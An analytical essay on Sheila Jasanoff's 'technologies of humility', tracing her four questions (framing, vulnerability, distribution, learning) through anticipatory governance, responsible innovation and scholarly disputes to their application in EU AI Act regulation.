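# Jasanoff's technologies of humility as a principle for governing AI

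## What Jasanoff argued in 2003

Technologies of humility are methods and institutional habits, rather than devices, that deal openly with what people do not know, cannot be sure of or cannot control. The term comes from Sheila Jasanoff's *Technologies of Humility* (2003), an article in the journal *Minerva* about how governments handle science and new technology. She contrasts them with "technologies of hubris", her name for predictive methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which in her view promise more control than they can give. The article's cases are chemical plants, polluted air and sterile seeds. It does not mention AI, so anyone who uses humility as a principle for AI regulation has to extend her argument.

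Jasanoff is a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School with a law degree and a doctorate. Her field, science and technology studies (STS), examines how science, technology and society shape one another. *What is STS?*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, traces the field's modern form to Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book on scientific revolutions and divides its research into two streams. The first studies how science works, including what makes a fact credible. The second studies the effects and control of technology, including who should take part in decisions about it. Jasanoff's 2003 article belongs mostly to the second stream. She won the Holberg Prize in 2022, and the committee's citation, in the prize's *Sheila Jasanoff*, counts her among the most influential scholars in developing STS.

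### Accidents and a worn-out bargain

Jasanoff's article opens with a list of disasters: the 1984 gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people; the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the nuclear accident at Chernobyl, both in 1986; blood supplies contaminated with the AIDS virus; mad cow disease; and the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. American theorists had mostly blamed such failures on avoidable error, especially inside large organizations. If they are right, the remedy is better management. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued instead that modern societies generate risk through the way they develop and use technology, so every advance brings both benefits and new uncertainties. Jasanoff leans toward Beck. In this view, experts cannot simply calculate the risk and remove it, and the pressing problem becomes the political one of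 how people are to live with it and who gets a say.

She also has a historical reason for thinking the old arrangements are worn out. In 1945 the engineer and presidential adviser Vannevar Bush wrote *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the report that shaped American science policy after the war. Under the "social contract for science" that grew out of it, the government paid for basic research, left scientists to run it, and got discoveries, innovations and trained people in return. Policy-makers assumed that knowledge would flow down a pipeline from the university to the market, and that peer review, in which specialists check one another's work, would keep it sound.

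In the 1980s the bargain began to weaken. Congress and the FBI investigated alleged misconduct in a laboratory headed by the Nobel laureate David Baltimore. He and his colleagues were eventually exonerated, but the suspicion of basic science remained. In the 1990s the National Science Foundation started asking its reviewers to judge a proposal's wider social implications as well as its technical merit.

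Governments had meanwhile come to depend on regulatory science, which had no place in Bush's scheme. Jasanoff, who had studied it in a 1990 book on expert advisory committees, uses the term for the research and testing that agencies rely on to guard against risk. The committees that review this research must decide questions that laboratory results alone can't settle, such as what counts as a "fine" particle or who the "maximally-exposed person" is in a rule on toxic air. Both decisions require measurement and a judgment about whom to protect. The companies that make the products do much of the testing, and regulators can ask only for information they have thought of needing. How little anyone knew about the long-term effects of many hazardous chemicals became clear only after disasters involving dioxin, PCBs and methyl isocyanate, the gas released at Bhopal.

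### Mode 2 and post-normal science

Jasanoff started from two existing accounts of how science had changed. Michael Gibbons and five co-authors introduced "Mode 2" in a 1994 book. *'Mode 2' Revisited* (Nowotny, Scott and Gibbons 2003), the introduction to the same issue of *Minerva*, contrasts it with "Mode 1", the older pattern in which autonomous scientists work within disciplines on problems those disciplines set. In Mode 2, researchers produce knowledge in the setting where it will be used. They combine methods from several fields and work in think-tanks, consultancies and activist groups as well as universities. They also have to talk with the people they study, and no single, stable set of peers decides what counts as good work. This last feature matters most to Jasanoff because once non-specialists help to judge quality, checking the science and answering to the public become, in practice,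 the same task.

Mode 2 is shaky support for Jasanoff's argument. The scholars who proposed it say themselves that they wrote reflective essays, not empirical studies, and concede that they neglected power relationships. Another contributor to the issue, Olle Edqvist, thought Mode 2 was the historical norm and Mode 1 the more recent development. In *Re-thinking new knowledge production*, Hessels and van Lente reviewed the literature and found that the idea captures important trends but has "severe conceptual problems"; they recommended investigating its five main claims separately. Jasanoff's argument depends little on Mode 2, however. She offers the changes in research as "at least a partial explanation" of why the public wants more of a say, and her criticisms of prediction rest on other grounds.

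Post-normal science, an idea of the philosophers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, is closer to Jasanoff's own proposal. Funtowicz (2021) reserves the term for decisions where "facts are uncertain, values in dispute, stakes high and decisions urgent", and gives rising sea levels and COVID-19 as examples. When uncertainty and stakes are both small, ordinary expertise is enough. As either rises, professional skill and judgment must supplement it. When either is high, specialists can no longer vouch for the evidence alone, and an "extended peer community" that includes the people affected should help check it. Those people may know local conditions that determine which data are relevant. Funtowicz admits that self-interest biases them, but he thinks experts are biased too.

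Jasanoff adopts the extended review but objects to the label. If social and normative considerations are so closely tied to the conclusions, she remarks in a footnote, one might as well call the product "socio-technical knowledge". She also reads the proposal as a demand for accountability, whereas Funtowicz still describes it as quality assurance. He insists that post-normal science adds to ordinary science and does not replace it, a claim Jasanoff had already made for humility.

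### Three charges against prediction

Jasanoff argues that governments developed predictive methods such as risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis and climate modeling to reassure the public and to keep science and industry moving. She grants that these methods bring discipline to analysis, but criticizes them on three grounds.

The first is blindness to uncertainty. Analysts focus on what they know how to measure, so a well-defined near-term hazard gets more attention than a vague one decades off. Technical skill makes this worse, because people mistake a rigorous analysis for a complete one.

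She also criticizes prediction for pre-empting political debate. People who object to a technology for reasons that do not fit the experts' vocabulary struggle to get a hearing. The judgments within the analysis pass as objective findings, and the experts themselves decide what counts as technical and what counts as political. Jasanoff gives no example here, but the "maximally-exposed person" from her account of advisory committees would work as one, because the term makes a choice about whom to protect look like a technical definition.

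Finally, she argues that predictive methods cannot absorb challenges from outside their own assumptions. Toxicologists have repeatedly refined their tests, she writes, while still assuming that people encounter one chemical at a time. People actually encounter many chemicals over long periods, and the chemicals may interact. Regulators have tended to treat such exposures as too messy to analyze and therefore irrelevant to their decisions. She sees the same problem after Bhopal. The chemical industry improved its internal accounting and its communication about risk, but nobody developed a way to assess the effects of moving a technology from one industrial culture to a very different one.

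Bhopal is the better of these two examples. Toxicologists could answer the complaint about single chemicals by testing mixtures, which would improve prediction, but no refinement of the chemistry would have led anyone to ask about industrial cultures. The article gives cases only for this last charge and relies on earlier scholarship for the other two. It does not measure how often predictive methods go wrong or whether any alternative does better.

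### The four questions

Jasanoff draws on studies of technological disasters, risk analysis and policy-relevant science to identify four "focal points": framing, vulnerability, distribution and learning. She pairs each with a question to ask of nearly any project meant to change how a society lives: what its purpose is, who will be hurt, who benefits, and how anyone can know.

The question about purpose concerns framing, or how people define the problem they are trying to solve. Testing chemicals one at a time cannot show the effects of combined exposures, however good the laboratories are. A belief that violence is genetic may discourage people from looking for social causes that a government could address. When the facts are uncertain, people are bound to disagree about the frame, often for a long time, and few governments have a systematic way to revise it. Jasanoff thinks the public could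 help with this.

On vulnerability, Jasanoff criticizes how risk analysts use physical and biological markers to sort people into groups, such as the most susceptible, the genetically predisposed, or children, and then calculate risk for each group. This leaves out history, place and social connections, any of which may determine how well different people cope with the same hazard. She wants people at risk to help analyze their own vulnerability, so that they become "active subjects" rather than entries in someone else's statistics. This is the least developed of her four discussions, and it includes no worked example.

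Jasanoff gives more evidence on distribution, nearly all of it about attempts that failed. Disputes over genetically modified food and stem cells had made ethics committees very prominent, but governments often bring them in at the end, to reassure the public that someone has considered the moral side. Ethics in this sense also misses much of who gains and who loses as a technology spreads through world markets. Europe briefly considered a "fourth hurdle" for biotechnology, a review of its social and economic impact, but dropped it. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment arguably had a duty to study such effects, but it closed in 1995. President Clinton's 1994 order on environmental justice produced few dramatic results. Jasanoff proposes that decision-makers, experts and citizens meet earlier, while research and development are still under way.

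Jasanoff's question about learning is "How can we know?" After a failure, she argues, people disagree about what the lesson is, and the causes may look different to those in power than to those they have excluded. In her account, theorists of learning tend to assume that the right lesson already exists and that the only issue is whether an institution will accept it. She would rather have a society weigh several explanations in public than settle on a single cause, and she calls this a modest aim.

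Jasanoff expects that participation built around these questions will neither harden people's positions nor lead to "endless deconstruction". That is a large promise, and she cites no trial of it. The research she does cite, on how governments had practiced participation, is discouraging.

### Why opening the doors is not enough

Jasanoff argues that democracies should routinely offer people from outside government, industry and the expert professions a chance to participate, but she does not think this solves the problem. People may lack the knowledge or money to use a formal procedure, or may be invited only after the real alternatives are gone. If the discussion has to stay within the language of risk assessment, they may be unable to raise a radical objection. Even timely participation does not necessarily lead to better decisions, because openness can intensify disputes as each side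 picks apart the other's evidence.

Jasanoff uses the Shelby Amendment as her American example of participation turning into a way "to challenge scientific points on political grounds". In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby of Alabama added a last-minute provision to a large spending bill, giving the public access to data from federally funded research. He particularly wanted the data from Harvard's Six Cities study of air pollution, which had provided key support for a strict federal limit on fine particles. The researchers had declined to release the raw data because they had promised participants confidentiality, as the Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* explains.

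The National Research Council's *Access to Research Data in the 21st Century* (2002), a workshop report, says that industry backed the amendment as a fair way to test the science behind costly rules, while scientists feared harassment and the loss of their subjects' privacy. The White House budget office then limited it to data behind published findings that an agency had used in making a legally binding decision. Few people had invoked it by the time of the workshop. The National Institutes of Health had received seven requests and granted four. Although the case is good evidence of what a disclosure rule can be meant to do, it is therefore weak evidence that this one did much harm.

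Monsanto's "Terminator" seeds illustrate what can happen without a public procedure. In 1998 the cotton seed company Delta and Pine Land patented a technique for making a crop's seeds sterile, so that farmers could not save them for the next season. Monsanto was planning to merge with the company. An activist group, the Rural Advancement Foundation International (RAFI), named the technique after the film, allied with the Rockefeller Foundation and campaigned against the technique worldwide until Monsanto backed down. Jasanoff reads the campaign as "popular technology assessment", carried out by activists because official bodies had failed to provide the accountability people wanted.

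Jasanoff gives RAFI more of the credit for Monsanto's concession than others do. Graham, in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, mentions the technology's uncertain commercial prospects and the damage to Monsanto's share price, but gives most weight to a rebuke from the Rockefeller Foundation's president. Monsanto also gave up little. Shapiro (1999), in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro*, pointed out that the company did not yet own any sterile-seed technology and that the product was at least five years from market. He kept open the option of switching off single traits in a crop, and RAFI, now the ETC Group (1999), immediately warned that related research would continue. These corrections don't undermine Jasanoff's use of the case, which requires only that farmers and their allies had no forum in which to argue with the company before it made its plans. Nothing in the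 other accounts suggests that they had one.

### A complement, and an untested one

Jasanoff accepts risk assessment, although the phrase "technologies of hubris" could suggest otherwise. Her stated purpose is "to complement the predictive approaches", and she asks for deliberation as well as analysis. But the article gives no rule for combining the two. For example, Jasanoff does not say which should prevail if assessors find a product safe enough but participants in the public discussion conclude that nobody needs it.

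Jasanoff closes by comparing the four focal points to "pebbles thrown into a pond, with untested force and unforeseeable ripples". She acknowledges that they may not be enough to bring about serious institutional change and offers them as starting points for a deeper public debate. Scholars later took up that debate, and some disputed whether humility is the right aim.

### The later version for digital technology

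Jasanoff (2007) reused the title *Technologies of Humility* for a one-page essay in *Nature*. A decade later she applied the idea to digital technology at the invitation of the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society. *Transactional Times* (Jasanoff, 2017), the slides for a talk there, covers much the same ground as *We need technologies of humility*, her short text on the institute's website. Hamer and Kool (2018) reprinted that text in *Decent Digitisation*, a collection of seventeen pieces on an ethical digital society.

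Her example in the short text is Venmo, an American payment app that tells each diner exactly what he or she owes. It makes paying easier, and Jasanoff suspects that it also wears away the habit of buying a round for friends. She then goes through the usual ways of taming a technology. Risk analysis is valuable, but it nearly always accepts the new product without asking why anyone needs it. Legal rights help, as when American courts extended privacy to telephone booths and cellphones, yet regulation tends to trail the market. In some sectors a few giants dominate the market and bend innovation to protect their share. Ethics committees favor individual values such as bodily integrity over collective ones such as equality. She would keep all of these and add four questions, whose wording had shifted since 2003:

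| Focal point | 2003 article | 2017 slides | Rathenau text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | What is the purpose? | What other ways can the (policy) questions be posed? | Is there another way to evaluate the need that this technology is addressing? |
| Vulnerability | Who will be hurt? | Who is most likely to be hurt? | Who is most likely to be hurt by this technology? |
| Distribution | Who benefits? | Who loses and who wins? | Who will win and who will lose with the adoption of this technology? |
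| Learning | How can we know? | How can we learn (and forecast) better? | How can we learn and improve our understanding of this technology? |

Some changes are small. The questions now cover losers as well as winners, and "most likely" adds a little probability to the question about harm. In the slides, the learning question also allows for forecasting, which fits her earlier view that humility should work alongside prediction. The framing question changed the most. A company could answer the 2003 version by stating a purpose. In the Rathenau text, the question is whether there is another way to look at the need itself, and one possible answer is that people could meet it without the technology.

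## Anticipatory governance and the scholarly dispute over humility

Jasanoff gave no procedure for asking her four questions. A related group of scholars, led by the political scientist David Guston at Arizona State University, developed procedures of roughly the kind she had in mind. They studied nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a meter, and called their approach anticipatory governance. Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, defines it as a society-wide capacity to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible".

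### Foresight, engagement and integration

Guston distinguishes anticipation from prediction. He traces the word to the Latin for taking something into possession beforehand, and connects it with "capacity". Foresight, the first of his three activities, means setting out several plausible futures for people to argue about, instead of picking the most likely one. His center's staff wrote short scenes based on the technical literature, asked nanotechnology researchers to remove errors, and circulated the scenes for discussion. They also held a workshop with a laboratory that was building a tabletop device to detect disease before symptoms appear, which led the scientists to change the focus of their research.

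Engagement is a two-way exchange between researchers and the public. The center's efforts ranged from monthly science cafés of 40 to 50 people to a national citizens' forum. Integration brings social scientists into laboratories as collaborators. One project trained ten doctoral students for twenty laboratory studies across North America, Western Europe and East Asia. Guston reports that the host scientists became more reflective and changed some of their practices, though he gives no counts. In *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008) argued that the three activities have to be done together because, for example, the public needs futures to discuss and a social scientist in a laboratory needs to know what the public values.

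Anticipatory governance resembles Jasanoff's approach in its treatment of framing and learning. A group that compares several futures can ask what the technology is for, and Guston wants a "capacity for social learning" that widens the choices open to a society. Integration goes further than her proposal for early meetings because it sends people into the laboratory.

Vulnerability and distribution received less attention. The center had planned four research themes, including one on environmental health and safety and another on equity and political economy. These two were the closest to the questions "who will be hurt?" and "who benefits?" The National Science Foundation had expected to spend about $13 million on a single center, but it split the money between two. Guston's center received $6.2 million and chose to drop those two themes, though equity later returned in a revised form.

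Guston does not cite Jasanoff in his article, although he had cited her earlier work elsewhere. He names other predecessors, including the futurist Alvin Toffler, who had called for "anticipatory democracy". Anticipatory governance resembles Jasanoff's technologies of humility, but the article provides no evidence that one came from the other.

Critics have also accused anticipatory governance of hubris, arguing that its closeness to science and technology makes it complicit in their overconfidence. Guston discusses this charge in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014). He replies that listening to people whom earlier discussions excluded may not be a complete solution, but can help push technology toward humane ends. The charge seems strongest against integration, because a social scientist who depends on a laboratory's goodwill has a reason to keep objections mild.

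### The 2008 citizens' forum

In spring 2008 the center held the National Citizens' Technology Forum, which Guston calls the most ambitious exercise in public engagement on nanotechnology in the United States. The organizers borrowed the design of the Danish consensus conference, in which a panel of lay people studies a topic, questions experts and writes recommendations. They spread the forum over six locations and held part of it online. The forum's topic was nanotechnology for human enhancement, meaning the improvement of healthy bodies and minds.

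Guston concludes that a representative selection of lay citizens can reach "discerning judgments" about an emerging technology. He concedes that concerns about the quality of the online part and the demands on participants were reasonable. He is judging an event he organized, but his conclusion still counts against the idea that such topics are too difficult for lay people.

Guston reports no effect on policy. The center designed the forum to show that such an event was possible, not to influence policy. He asks who will run one "with the goal of directly influencing policy", and by 2010 the program that paid for his center was due to end. He thinks anticipatory governance still needs the right incentives and a political coalition. His model is the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which encouraged American universities to commercialize their research by letting them earn money from patents. No agency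 or company had a comparable reason to heed a citizens' panel. The forum therefore adds little evidence for or against Jasanoff's larger hope, expressed in 2003, that the right kind of participation would improve how societies govern technology.

### Responsible innovation and the move to AI

In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten proposed a framework for responsible innovation with four dimensions: anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. The first two largely match Guston's foresight and engagement. Reflexivity means researchers and their funders examine their own assumptions, including how they have framed the problem. Responsiveness means they change course in light of what they learn. It is the most useful addition because the 2008 forum lacked it. Vulnerability and distribution are again not separate dimensions, but they can come up under inclusion if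 the organizers invite the people who stand to lose.

Miles Brundage applied this framework to AI in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a dissertation that Guston supervised. He found existing efforts to govern AI weak on all four dimensions. Anticipation was underdeveloped and reflexivity too low. People had interpreted inclusion narrowly and had done very little in response to the ethical concerns that surfaced. He argued that AI poses a special difficulty because it is a general-purpose technology. Developers cannot easily list its uses in advance, so they have to think about misuse before they decide what to publish.

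Brundage then ran a scenario workshop in June 2017, surveyed experts, and built formal models of how AI development might go. He used one of the models to examine talk of an "AI arms race". In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the others do. In a Stag Hunt, each prefers to cooperate as long as it trusts the others to do the same. The remedy depends on which game the developers are in, and Brundage found that people talking about a race had seldom asked which one applied. He reports that participants found the workshop useful for thinking about different futures, which is encouraging but does not show that it improved any decision.

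These are mainly methods for experts. Brundage says he explored inclusion and responsiveness less, and warns that without wider participation the tools of anticipation "might be used to entrench power". This is close to Jasanoff's worry about prediction. The public was one of the three original concerns of anticipatory governance, but the first long application to AI mostly left it for future work.

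Governments have since adopted this vocabulary. In 2024 the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, issued a framework for the anticipatory governance of emerging technologies, including AI. Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. The framework keeps foresight and engagement under slightly different names and makes regulation, which Guston treated as one option among many, a separate element.

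### Who counts as an expert?

All of these schemes assume that more people should have a say. In their 2002 article "The Third Wave of Science Studies", the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans questioned how far that should go. They accepted that people without scientific credentials can gain expertise through experience. But they held that technical decisions need a limit on who counts as an expert, and that having a stake in the outcome does not make someone an expert.

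Jasanoff replied in 2003 with "Breaking the Waves in Science Studies". She argued that analysts cannot identify the experts first and leave the politics for later, because institutions and political cultures help determine who counts as an expert. She also thought Collins and Evans had mistaken the purpose of participation. In her view, citizens take part to challenge how experts have framed an issue and to hold them to account, and they need no technical expertise for that.

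The hardest case for Jasanoff is the British revolt against the vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), which partly prompted the 2002 article. Some parents were convinced that the vaccine had caused their children's autism. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) point out in *Virtual diversity revisited* that epidemiologists had found no detectable rise in autism in countries that adopted the vaccine. They write that seeing symptoms soon after an injection is overwhelming for a parent but "statistically meaningless". They accuse colleagues in STS, "led by Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne", of siding with the parents and never retracting their support, even as measles returned.

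They offer little evidence against Jasanoff herself. They rely on their own memory of the debates, and the specific remarks they report come from Wynne and from Jerome Ravetz, who co-developed post-normal science. According to Evans's notes, both men said at a 2008 workshop that the parents were asking "relevant questions" and that others were dismissing them unreasonably. They also quote a 2022 talk in which Jasanoff described the authority of expert institutions as political, like that of elected bodies, but that view is compatible with accepting vaccination.

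The accusation does expose a gap in her position, however. Her four questions give parents good grounds to ask what a vaccination program is for, who bears its rare harms and how officials treat people who report them. But they give an agency no guidance on what to do when participants insist on a factual claim that the evidence contradicts. Jasanoff (2020) argues in *No Funeral Bells* that debates about public facts "have always also been debates about social meanings". This may well explain why statistics failed to reassure some parents, but it does not make the statistics less reliable.

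By 2025 the two camps agreed on more than their tone suggests. Collins and colleagues accept that values pervade scientific practice and that scientists should advise while policymakers decide. The remaining disagreement is largely about who should bring lay knowledge into a technical debate. Because most citizens cannot spend years learning the science, Collins and colleagues propose "virtual diversity", in which someone learns a community's experience well enough to represent it among specialists.

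Shobita Parthasarathy, a critic of Collins and colleagues, tested their idea against the case of contaminated water in Flint, Michigan. Marc Edwards, a specialist in lead in water, established that the river water had leached lead from the pipes, and his intervention led the city to change its supply. Parthasarathy argues that his focus on lead kept him from appreciating other problems, such as Legionnaires' disease. Collins and colleagues emphasize what Edwards achieved, and say that a more complete practitioner would have dealt with all the complaints. This defense is weak because it lets them blame any failure on the practitioner instead of the method.

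The MMR dispute depended on one causal claim that epidemiologists could test, and had tested. Collins and Evans have the stronger argument for problems of that kind. In Flint, part of the difficulty was knowing which problems to look for, and an expert's specialty can make that harder. Jasanoff has the stronger argument for problems like this. Neither side offers a reliable way to tell, at the start of a controversy, which kind of problem it involves.

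### Can humility excuse officials?

Another group of critics doubted whether humility was the right aim. Boston Review's fall 2021 forum, *Humility in Pandemic Times*, opened with an essay by Jasanoff on COVID-19, followed by responses from four people. Jasanoff argued that American officials had prepared for a pandemic with too much faith in prediction and control, and again called for technologies of humility.

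The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argued that humility suits ignorance that is unavoidable because the evidence does not exist yet or the system is too complex to predict. Other ignorance, she argued, results from choices about what to study. The Global Health Security Index, which rated countries' readiness for epidemics, left out political polarization, trust and income inequality. Early COVID-19 models from Imperial College London and the University of Washington focused on short-term health outcomes and left out the effects of isolation, delayed treatment and economic collapse. Researchers could have studied all of these things. Pamuk objected that calling for humility about such gaps can "excuse not knowing what was in fact knowable" and let officials avoid responsibility.

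Jasanoff answered that she was recommending institutional mechanisms and "a collective practice of societal self-reflection", and had never meant a personal attitude. She agreed emphatically that choices shape ignorance, and said this was why policymakers must frame a problem correctly before they look for facts. In her view, American officials kept trying to fill gaps in knowledge about the biology of pandemics when they should have been asking about the political setting in which their decisions would take effect.

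This answers half of the objection. Pamuk had written that humility directs people to what they cannot do and does not help them choose better among the things they can do. That does not fairly describe the framing question, which is a way of finding what people have chosen not to know. Jasanoff's 2003 example of toxicologists who kept testing chemicals one at a time is a case of such ignorance.

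The other half concerns blame, and the reply does not help much with it. If an official says after a disaster that nobody could have known, someone has to establish whether the knowledge was out of reach or the agency had decided not to look. A collective practice of reflection could blur that distinction as easily as a personal attitude could, particularly if the society considers several explanations instead of settling on a single cause, as Jasanoff recommends. An agency could guard against this by recording in advance which questions it had decided not to study, and why. Such a record would fit her approach, but the four questions do not require one.

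Jay S. Kaufman, an epidemiologist, attributed the problem to values. He argued that the governors of Florida and Texas fought mask rules because they had different priorities, not because they were overconfident about the risks, and that changing those priorities would take a political movement. He noted that the United States had suffered more than 244 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 150 in Cuba and 93 in Vietnam, both much poorer countries. Those countries differ from the United States in too many ways for the figures to show that ideology was the cause. But his main point holds without them. Asking about a policy's purpose can reveal a conflict of values, but resolving that conflict still requires one side to win.

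The historian Alexandre White, in *The Lives of Others*, wanted humility to include the conviction that other people's lives matter as much as one's own. He described an 1866 conference on cholera in Constantinople, where French delegates proposed stopping all sea traffic from Arabian ports if the disease broke out in Mecca. Pilgrims would have had to stay there or cross the desert, where many would have died. Muslim delegates at the conference explained exactly who would be hurt. The measure passed anyway, and only the absence of an epidemic that year kept it from taking effect.

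## The case for applying the four questions to AI regulation

### What Jasanoff has said about AI

In spring 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In "What worries us about AI?", an essay for HKS Magazine, Jasanoff rejected both this proposal and the self-regulation that some critics preferred. American entrepreneurs are usually free to build what they like until someone shows a plausible threat. She thought this approach might work for self-contained products such as vaccines, but not for a technology with as many uses as AI. She cared less about the length of a pause than about what people would do with it.

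Jasanoff's precedent was the moratorium of 1974, when molecular biologists halted some of their work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. She argued that the moratorium, which many people regard as a success, let scientists claim that they alone should regulate their research, and that they then defined the problem too narrowly. They prepared for accidental releases, while much of the public turned out to care about what they would eat and what kinds of farming seemed natural.

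The same episode provides better evidence for public participation than her essay does. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes what happened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, after the federal government issued guidelines in June 1976 based on the scientists' own recommendations. The mayor called a public hearing, and the city set up a review board under threat of a ban on the research. The board met in public twice a week that autumn, and scientists explained their experiments to nonspecialists. Residents wanted a biohazards committee and regular inspections, which went beyond the federal rules. The city passed an ordinance in February 1977, and Cambridge became a center of the biotechnology industry.

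Cambridge's universities probably explain most of that success. Still, the case shows that nonspecialists can help a city settle rules for a new science within months, and that stricter rules need not drive the science away. Unlike the 2008 forum on nanotechnology, the Cambridge board had a government waiting for its answer.

In the Harvard Gazette podcast *Is AI friend or foe?* (2024), Jasanoff complained that people who linked AI with extinction seldom explained how it would happen, though they described the technology's promises in detail. When a statistician described health algorithms that nudge patients, she asked whether a society worried about obesity should also discuss how packaged snacks get into children's lunchboxes. A computer scientist mentioned a study in which ChatGPT had helped less-skilled workers most, and Jasanoff asked what would follow if it could replace those workers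 but not highly skilled ones. She said that people must cultivate humility "alongside hubris", and she welcomed closer monitoring of AI, provided that someone settled who was responsible for it.

She gave a lecture in Johannesburg on November 1, 2023, as part of the Holberg Prize's *The South Africa Conversations 2023*. In the abstract, published as *Constitutions 2.0*, she proposed that new technologies were changing the boundaries of the self, the timing of political action, and the relations between knowledge and power. She called for constitutional thinking across national borders that attends to the tension between those who create a technology and those who are subject to it. Her argument concerns who has the authority to make rules for AI, a question that comes before any choice of regulatory method.

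Jasanoff's work on social media gives reason to doubt that good questions are enough. The abstract of her paper "Sovereigns and Subjects in the Digital Age", in the Ash Center's *GETTING-Plurality Research Workshop*, describes three strong arguments for regulating Facebook: privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and children's health and safety. Critics had already asked who was being hurt and had answers, but all three arguments failed because Congress was unwilling to restrain a major source of economic growth.

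### How scholars have carried her work into AI law

Amodio's *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance* (2025) is the fullest application. Her main framework is post-normal science, but she cites Jasanoff's 2003 article twice and treats citizens' assemblies and focus groups as technologies of humility. She argues that the EU's AI Act contradicts itself by treating AI as unpredictable and constantly changing while relying on companies to certify it as safe before they sell it.

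Amodio prefers the approach of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its readiness assessment brings government, business, academia and civil society together to review a country's preparations for AI, and the first group to try it included 50 countries. A separate ethical impact assessment involves consulting the people a system may affect, and can cover whether the system should be deployed at all. This is close to what Jasanoff wants. But Amodio's examples of the impact assessment are hypothetical, and she reports no system that it changed or stopped. She is also comparing voluntary tools with a law that regulators can enforce.

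Other scholars borrow less from the 2003 article. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses Jasanoff's later idea of "civic epistemologies", the ways a society publicly tests claims and comes to accept them. It derives practical advice from this idea, including plain-language rulebooks, logs of rule changes, and recurring public forums. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, mentions Jasanoff in one sentence, for the idea that the public's ability to evaluate a technology can fall behind the technology.

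Rost's paper scores six ways of governing AI against standards from political theory. It rates the AI Act as "strained" on legitimacy, accountability and non-domination, the last of which requires that affected people can effectively contest decisions about them. The Act does better on the power to correct or withdraw a system. A supporter of humility would expect this pattern, in which officials can act against a product but the public has little say. However, the ratings are one analyst's judgment, and Rost calls for others to repeat them.

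### Framing: a law built around purposes

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their intended use. A program for screening job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would face almost none. Every provider would therefore have had to answer a version of Jasanoff's first question. General-purpose models upset this plan because the same model can draft a poem, screen job applicants or write software, and its developer can't list every use in advance.

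Legislators responded with separate rules for these models. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Orwat, Bareis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the final Act places extra duties on models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when developers train a model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can change this threshold, and it can also designate models below it using criteria such as capabilities and number of users.

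The threshold is useful because a developer can estimate the number before training ends and regulators don't have to wait for harm. But it measures what went into a model, so regulators can't use it to tell what the model is for or whether another solution would meet the same need.

In *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, Khutsishvili (2025) makes a broader criticism without invoking Jasanoff. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Khutsishvili argues that nobody can reliably estimate these for models used in so many settings. She thinks fixed legal categories give regulators false confidence, and recommends anticipatory governance instead. Her claim that the Act attributes systemic risk mainly to a model's technical features is too strong, since the passage she quotes also mentions misuse, reach and methods of distribution. The Commission can also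 revise the threshold, so the category is less rigid than she suggests, but neither point undermines her argument about probabilities.

Orwat and colleagues find a framing problem even where a system's purpose is clear. The Act is meant to protect fundamental rights such as dignity, privacy and equal treatment, but people disagree about what these require. To assess a risk to equality, someone must decide which idea of fairness to use, how to measure it, and how much unfairness is acceptable. Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so companies can make political choices during technical work. Jasanoff made the same criticism of risk assessment in 2003.

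The Act does address purpose directly in its list of banned practices, which includes certain kinds of social scoring and manipulation. Lawmakers decided that these uses were unacceptable however well the product worked. Amodio argues that the law mostly treats the danger of high-risk uses as a technical problem that providers can reduce to an acceptable level.

### Vulnerability and distribution: who fills in the assessment?

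Article 27 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, comes closest to addressing the question of who will be hurt. It requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and for how long they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, and what specific harms those groups may suffer. They must also explain how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain, and send the results to a regulator.

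The article does not require the organization to consult the people affected. One of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs with no binding force of their own, suggests involving affected people's representatives where appropriate. A welfare office could therefore meet the duty by having its own staff list "benefit claimants" as an affected group and write down the likely harms. Jasanoff criticized this kind of exercise in 2003 for excluding the people at risk. People may later be entitled to an explanation of a decision that an AI system helped to make, but by then the system is already in use.

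Article 27 also covers only harms, so an organization need not say who will gain, or whether the gains will go to the people who bear the risks. The Act has no equivalent of the "fourth hurdle", the review of social and economic effects that Europe once considered for biotechnology.

Distribution also matters when the rules are written. The Act states many requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards. Two private organizations, CEN and CENELEC, are leading the development of these standards. Once the EU has officially published a reference to a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the law. CEN and CENELEC have tried to widen participation, and their AI committee has a task group on inclusiveness. But Amodio points out that large companies can pay staff to draft proposals and attend meetings, while consumer groups and trade unions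 often lack the time, money and expertise. Jasanoff warned of this problem in 2003.

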